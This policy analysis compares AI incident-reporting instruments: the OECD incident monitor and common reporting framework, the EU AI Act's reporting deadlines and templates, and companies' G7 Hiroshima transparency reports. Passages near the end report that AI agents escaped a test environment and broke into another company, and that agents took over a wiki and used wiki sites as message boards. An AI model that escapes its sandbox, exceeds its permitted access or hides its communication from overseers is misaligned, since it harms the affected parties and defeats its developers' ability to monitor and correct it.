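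Other industries use more than two reporting systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, flight attendants and air traffic controllers. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that the agency's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Staff of the air traffic organisation supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that the agency had already received from elsewhere.

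This is a good argument for a common format, since reports from many channels are much easier to combine if they contain the same fields. Wei and Heim cite a 2024 proposal by Dixon and Frase for a single reporting standard that government, industry and non-profits would all use.

It is a weaker argument for giving everybody the same form. MedWatch, the American system for reporting problems with medicines, has different forms for different kinds of reporter. The OECD could do the same and still base every form on its 29 criteria. A question about software licences is irrelevant to the victim of the scam, while a form for model developers could reasonably include more technical questions than the OECD now asks.

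The OECD specified only a reporting format because countries have different laws and policies, which is much the same reason it left the scope of its definitions to each jurisdiction. Perset and colleagues add that a country may want further guidelines for those with privileged access, for instance to obtain information about causes. Limiting the framework to a format probably makes it easier to accept, but a country could adopt all 29 criteria and still receive no reports.

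### The EU's deadlines and forms

The EU, which wants its incident reporting to align with the OECD framework, has made many of these decisions in law. *Article 73* of the AI Act obliges the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the national authority immediately, and at the latest:

- 15 days after becoming aware of it, in most cases;
- 10 days after, if someone has died;
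- two days after, for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.

The provider may send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could obscure the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

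The form for these reports is the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), which is also a draft. About ten of the OECD's 29 criteria have a clear counterpart in it, including the description, the date, the system's name and version, the type of harm and the actions taken. The form has no separate fields for the training data, the level of autonomy, the interaction of several AI systems or supporting material. It does have fields for a serial number, a lot number and a firmware version, which seem better suited to physical devices than to software such as a program that screens job applicants.

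The EU form covers what happens after the first report much better than the OECD's criteria do. Providers mark each report as initial, follow-up or final, give the expected date of the next one, and eventually explain the root cause. The OECD's criteria include none of this, although the facts about an incident often emerge over months, as they did with Hugging Face. The OECD plans to let people add to existing reports, which would solve part of the problem.

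The data would be incomplete even if the forms matched perfectly. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, reports only infringements of fundamental rights. It reports deaths and injuries under the separate rules for medical devices. A researcher who counted deaths from the AI Act's reports alone would therefore miss those caused by faulty diagnostic devices. Similar exceptions apply to critical infrastructure and to many financial firms.

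General-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models behind products such as chatbots, come under a different article. Their providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The OECD's question about actions taken, by contrast, is optional. The Commission published a template for the EU reports on 4 November 2025, with fields based on the EU's code of practice for such models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

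act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a company doesn't admit wrongdoing by filing such a report. The form for high-risk systems has a similar disclaimer. The OECD may need one too, because a company that used open submission would have to state how its own system was linked to the harm, and its lawyers might well object to ticking "direct cause".

A reporting template doesn't help if a company doesn't think it has to report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had not formally reported a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company must report it.

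The rules for high-risk systems are further from taking effect. The Act required guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) came out eight weeks late and invited comments until 7 November. The guidance is still listed as a draft.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for systems built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, so the later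 dates probably determine when reports begin to arrive.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the same law gives the AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and that the office itself will receive serious incident reports about those systems.

### Open submission is still in development

Perset and colleagues expected open submissions to AIM to show how well the framework works in practice. As of 2 December 2026, 21 months after the framework came out, the OECD still described the submission process on its methodology page as "currently being developed". Meanwhile, AIM uses some of the criteria, such as country and industry, but a language model fills them in from news articles, so this hardly tests whether a victim or an engineer can answer the questions.

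The OECD has also encouraged national authorities to try the framework, but its methodology page has no results from any trial. In a simple trial, an authority could give the same ten incidents to several people and see how often they choose the same severity and the same link.

The OECD will also have to decide who checks the reports people submit. It wants anyone to be able to report, but it also wants reports to meet certain quality standards. Only one of the 29 criteria, supporting material, does much to show whether a report is true. A competitor could submit a false report, or a hundred customers could report the same outage. The AIID has people review each submission, and Perset and colleagues think the OECD can learn from that process. Adding human reviewers would be a large change for AIM, which has none now.

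## What companies disclose about incidents in Hiroshima reports, and how this connects

Companies know far more about their own incidents than journalists or victims do, so their Hiroshima reports could fill many of the gaps that news articles and victims' forms leave. The code of conduct gives them some reason to do so. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) calls the code the flagship document of the Hiroshima process. Under Action 2, an organisation should look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after it deploys a system, deal with what it finds, and document incidents reported to it. Under Action 4, it should work towards sharing information with other developers, governments, civil society and academics, and reporting incidents to them. Both actions leave the organisation to judge what is appropriate, though.

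### Eight questions about procedure

In 2025 the OECD turned the code into a questionnaire. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has eight questions that mention incidents:

| Question | What the OECD asked |
|---|---|
| 1b | How the organisation identifies and evaluates risks, including incidents |
| 1d | Whether it uses incident reports, including other organisations' reports, to identify risks (yes or no) |
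| 1e | Whether a diverse set of people can report incidents to it, and whether it rewards disclosure |
| 1f | Whether it has a way to receive reports from third parties |
| 2h | How it addresses incidents, including after deployment |
| 4d | Whether and how it documents the steps it takes after a reported incident |
| 4e | How it shares information about incidents with others |
| 4f | Whether it shares incident information with relevant stakeholders, and whether it does so publicly |

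A company can answer all eight questions in full without mentioning a single incident, because they cover how it handles incidents, not whether it has had any. Question 4f comes closest to asking for incidents. A company could answer it by listing the incidents it has made public, but "yes, when appropriate" is also an acceptable answer.

The OECD also didn't define "incident" in the questionnaire, although it had defined the term nine months earlier. Companies had to decide for themselves what the word meant.

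### What four companies answered in 2025

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's handling of incidents in fairly full detail. OpenAI logs significant incidents, looks for the root cause, records the lessons and keeps documentation for its security audits. It informs customers and partners directly, tells regulators where the law requires it, and "occasionally" publishes information. Before disclosing an incident, it weighs transparency against security and confidentiality. This is a sensible process, but the report doesn't give even a rough number of incidents for the previous year.

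OpenAI's report does point to some real events. Its answer to a question about research and best practices links to five OpenAI publications on malicious use, including one about a covert Iranian influence operation. Some of the operations described in these publications could well be AI incidents, but OpenAI's answers on incidents mention them only in passing.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers nearly every question about incidents only by referring the reader to a section of the Transparency Hub on Anthropic's website. The company can change that website at any time, so these answers leave no fixed record of what it told the OECD in April 2025. The one specific answer, to question 4f, cites an agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers.

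The Japanese technology company NEC discloses less than OpenAI but is much blunter about it. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), NEC says it reports problems to the customer concerned and fixes them, and that it has no programme to reward people who disclose vulnerabilities. On public reporting of incidents, it answers "Not publicly shared." This is arguably better than OpenAI's answer because readers know exactly what to expect.

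Fujitsu, another Japanese company, requires employees to report incidents and takes outside reports through a web form and a hotline. Fujitsu's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) also says that after a security incident, staff investigate the cause, determine the extent of the damage, restore the system and try to prevent a repeat.

All four companies answered "yes" to 1d, so that answer doesn't distinguish them. OpenAI, Anthropic and NEC don't mention AIM, the AIID or the common reporting framework in their answers to the eight questions. The framework's absence is unsurprising because it was less than seven weeks old in mid-April 2025, but AIM had been public since late 2023.

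NEC, Fujitsu and, to some extent, OpenAI also describe procedures that come from information security. Those procedures suit a stolen password better than the letting agency's mistaken score. The mistaken score involved no break-in or software crash, so a security team might never log an incident like it.

### What changed in version 2.0

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new version replaces many of the open questions with tick-box lists, so answers are easier to compare and quicker to write.

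The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* improves some of the questions on incidents. It adds an open follow-up to the old yes-or-no question about incident reports, question 2.B, on how an organisation uses such reports to spot new problems, update its risk assessments and trigger corrective action. In 23.A, a company may also give its thresholds for telling senior leaders or outsiders about an incident. Question 13 covers root-cause analysis and emergency controls for AI agents, such as the ability to interrupt them partway through a task.

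The question about public reporting became less specific in version 2.0. In 2025 the OECD asked directly whether a company reports incident-related information publicly. Version 2.0 has a box marked "Publicly" in 3C, but the questions there cover risks, incidents and vulnerabilities together. A company that publishes notices about software bugs but discloses no incidents could truthfully tick it. The next question is about what type of information the company shares, but readers would see the difference only if the company chose to explain it.

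The OECD also recommends questions 3 and 4, on receiving, sharing and rewarding reports, mainly to companies that develop models or applications. Deployers, which use AI systems, may answer them "where relevant". This seems a mistake, since a deployer such as a hospital or bank will often see the harm before the developer does.

No question in version 2.0 requires a list of events.

### The reports published in October 2026

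On 2 October 2026 the OECD published 31 reports, including new ones from OpenAI, Microsoft, NEC and Fujitsu for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's new report is for the second quarter, and Google's apparently is too.

The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, within OpenAI's reporting period, but leaving it out of the report wouldn't necessarily mean OpenAI was hiding something. The reporting period appears to show roughly when a company filed its answers, rather than which events they cover. OpenAI's first report, for the second quarter of 2025, came out on 15 April, only two weeks into the quarter, so it could hardly have been an account of that quarter. OpenAI could have filed its new answers before or after it announced its role in the break-in on 21 July. Even a report from late September could omit the break-in and still answer every question.

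More than 50 organisations, including Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral, had pledged to use version 2.0 at its launch. None of those three has a 2026 report on the OECD's list, whose latest entry dates from 19 November.

### Comparability and the case for flexibility

The OECD analysed the first 20 submissions in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) and wrote in its summary that they offer "unprecedented insight into the inner workings of the AI industry". That may be fair for governance and testing, but it seems too generous for incidents, given the answers above. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'*, is less positive about the same analysis, writing that the answers vary widely, partly because the questionnaire had so little structure.

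The reports also varied in length. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists Microsoft's at 60 pages, OpenAI's at 30 and Anthropic's at 10. The study, written for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, draws on 24 submissions and 110 survey responses. It found that the submitted answers were high-level and hard to verify, and that the format limits comparison and leaves people unsure who the reports are for.

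There is still a reasonable case for loose questions, because they let very different organisations take part. The participants include OpenAI and a preparatory school in Korea, and a questionnaire written for one would suit the other badly. In feedback to the OECD, some companies said they didn't know whether to write about particular models or company-wide policy, or whether to answer as a developer or a deployer. Many also found the internal work of preparing a report, such as getting departments to agree on terms and responsibilities, as valuable as the report itself.

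This argument is stronger for questions about governance than for questions about incidents. A school and an AI developer need different risk procedures, but both can report whether one of their systems injured someone last year. If the OECD defined an incident and set a severity threshold, most small participants could answer "none".

### What the OECD checks

According to the FAQ in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check only that the organisation is in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question, and that its links work. They don't assess the substance of the answers, although they may ask for supporting information that stays private. Organisations attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge.

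The main sanction is removal from the "HAIP Brand" page, which shows participants' names and logos (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process). The OECD may remove an organisation that gives inaccurate information, acts "in a manner that is not in line with its submission", ignores a request for more information, or doesn't report for over a year.

It is hard to say how the conduct rule would apply to a real incident. In 2025 OpenAI told the OECD that it tests unreleased models in high-security environments with restricted access, logging and monitoring. A year later its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company. One could argue that this conduct was inconsistent with the report. OpenAI could reply that it did have the secure environments it described, and that one of them failed. The FAQ doesn't settle this, and it doesn't name anyone responsible for finding contradictions.

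The rule also gives companies a reason to be vague. If NEC began to publish some incidents and not others, its unqualified statement would become wrong. OpenAI's promise to share information when appropriate would remain accurate whatever it did, or nearly so, and similar wording would be safer for a company worried about delisting.

### How far the three instruments connect

The instruments differ in nearly everything except their subject:

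| | AIM | Common reporting framework | Hiroshima reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit recorded | An event in the news | One incident or hazard | One organisation's practices |
| Author | Language models, working from articles | Anyone who submits a report | The organisation itself |
| Trigger | Press coverage | A submitter's choice, or a national duty to report | The organisation's choice to take part |
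| Timing | Within days of the first coverage | Left to whoever runs the scheme | Once a year |
| Verification | Automated checks of relevance, none of the facts | Supporting material; the OECD has yet to decide who checks it | Eligibility, completeness and working links |
| Audience | The public, researchers and policymakers | The authority or database that receives the report | The public, customers, governments and other companies |

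The OECD has long seen some value in connecting its incident work to the Hiroshima reports. Perset and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that understanding how their framework aligns with reporting under the G7 code would help its uptake. Version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire makes a small connection by naming the OECD's incidents site, which hosts AIM, in two questions. Question 3A gives the site as an example of a body that might have access to a company's reporting mechanisms, and question 6 lists it with the AIID as a possible partner in reducing risks.

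In practice, these mentions do very little to connect the Hiroshima reports to AIM. The incidents site is in the same row as standards bodies such as ISO and IEEE, so a company that works only with ISO would tick the same box as one that sends the OECD every incident. Companies also cannot yet use open submission to AIM.

Two further steps would help more, though neither is part of version 2.0. The simpler one is to print the OECD's definition of an AI incident beside the questions, so that companies would at least know that incidents include biased credit scores as well as data breaches.

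The other suggestion is to let companies cite incident records in their answers. Most questions in Version 2.0 already have a similar field for tools and metrics from the OECD's catalogue. With a matching field beside 2.B, a company could cite the AIM record of an incident and explain what it changed afterwards. It could also fill in the parts of the common reporting framework that outsiders can't, such as the eight questions that the victim of the Brad Pitt scam could not answer.

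If OpenAI cited AIM for the Hugging Face break-in, it would have at least eleven records to choose from and could pick the most flattering. Citing all of them and marking which ones describe the same attack would help the OECD identify duplicates that its software missed. Until AIM merges its duplicates, the AIID's single entry would be easier to cite.

Companies could raise three objections, and cost is probably the weakest. Extra forms could deter small firms, but a firm without incidents would leave the field empty. A large developer might have thousands of minor incidents, so the OECD could ask only for serious ones. Version 2.0 has an optional question about the staff time and money that compliance takes, and the answers should show whether companies find the present burden heavy.

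Confidentiality is a more serious problem. The OECD publishes submissions in full and forbids companies from including confidential, proprietary or personal information. A company with an unfixed security flaw also has good reason not to disclose it. Companies could still cite incident records that are already public, but then the scheme would mostly cover incidents that journalists had already found.

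Liability is the hardest objection to answer. A company is solely responsible for what it submits, including anything it discloses by accident, and a plaintiff could quote the report in court. A company that cites an AIM record might also seem to accept a summary that a language model got wrong. The OECD could help by adding a disclaimer like the one on the EU's draft form, but a court may still treat the company's own description of events as evidence. This would give companies a reason to leave the field blank, especially those with the most to report.

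### Disclosure by other routes

Companies already share some information outside the OECD's instruments, including through the Frontier Model Forum agreement that Anthropic cited, but that agreement is narrow. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, it covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It focuses on national security and public safety, including advanced cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, so a romance scam or an unfair rejection by a letting agency would fall outside it. The institute also found the details of how companies use the agreement unclear.

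The institute also found no framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents, although it noted that the company regularly publishes about malicious use. A later review by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, covered 13 model providers. Smith reports on the website AIhub that people know more than ever about how AI is used but still don't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

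On 5 September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, following a news investigation into a German wiki the agents had taken over, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The company said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing what happens when its systems behave unexpectedly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. It promised to publish a framework "in the coming weeks" and said it was working with dozens of regulators.

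OpenAI treated the two events differently because it considered the Hugging Face break-in a security incident, for which it had a standard procedure, and the wiki takeover another case of misalignment, meaning that the agents did something their developer didn't intend. It thought the takeover was similar to cases it had already shared. The Next Web adds that the takeover doesn't fit neatly into the EU code of practice either, because the code's deadlines are for security breaches and serious harm.

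The OECD's terms fit the case better. The takeover was at least a hazard, and it was an incident if the damage to the wiki counts as harm to property or to the community that edited it. The common reporting framework also has criteria for a system's autonomy and for interactions between several AI systems, both of which are important for understanding agents that used a wiki to talk to each other. OpenAI could build its disclosure standard on those criteria.
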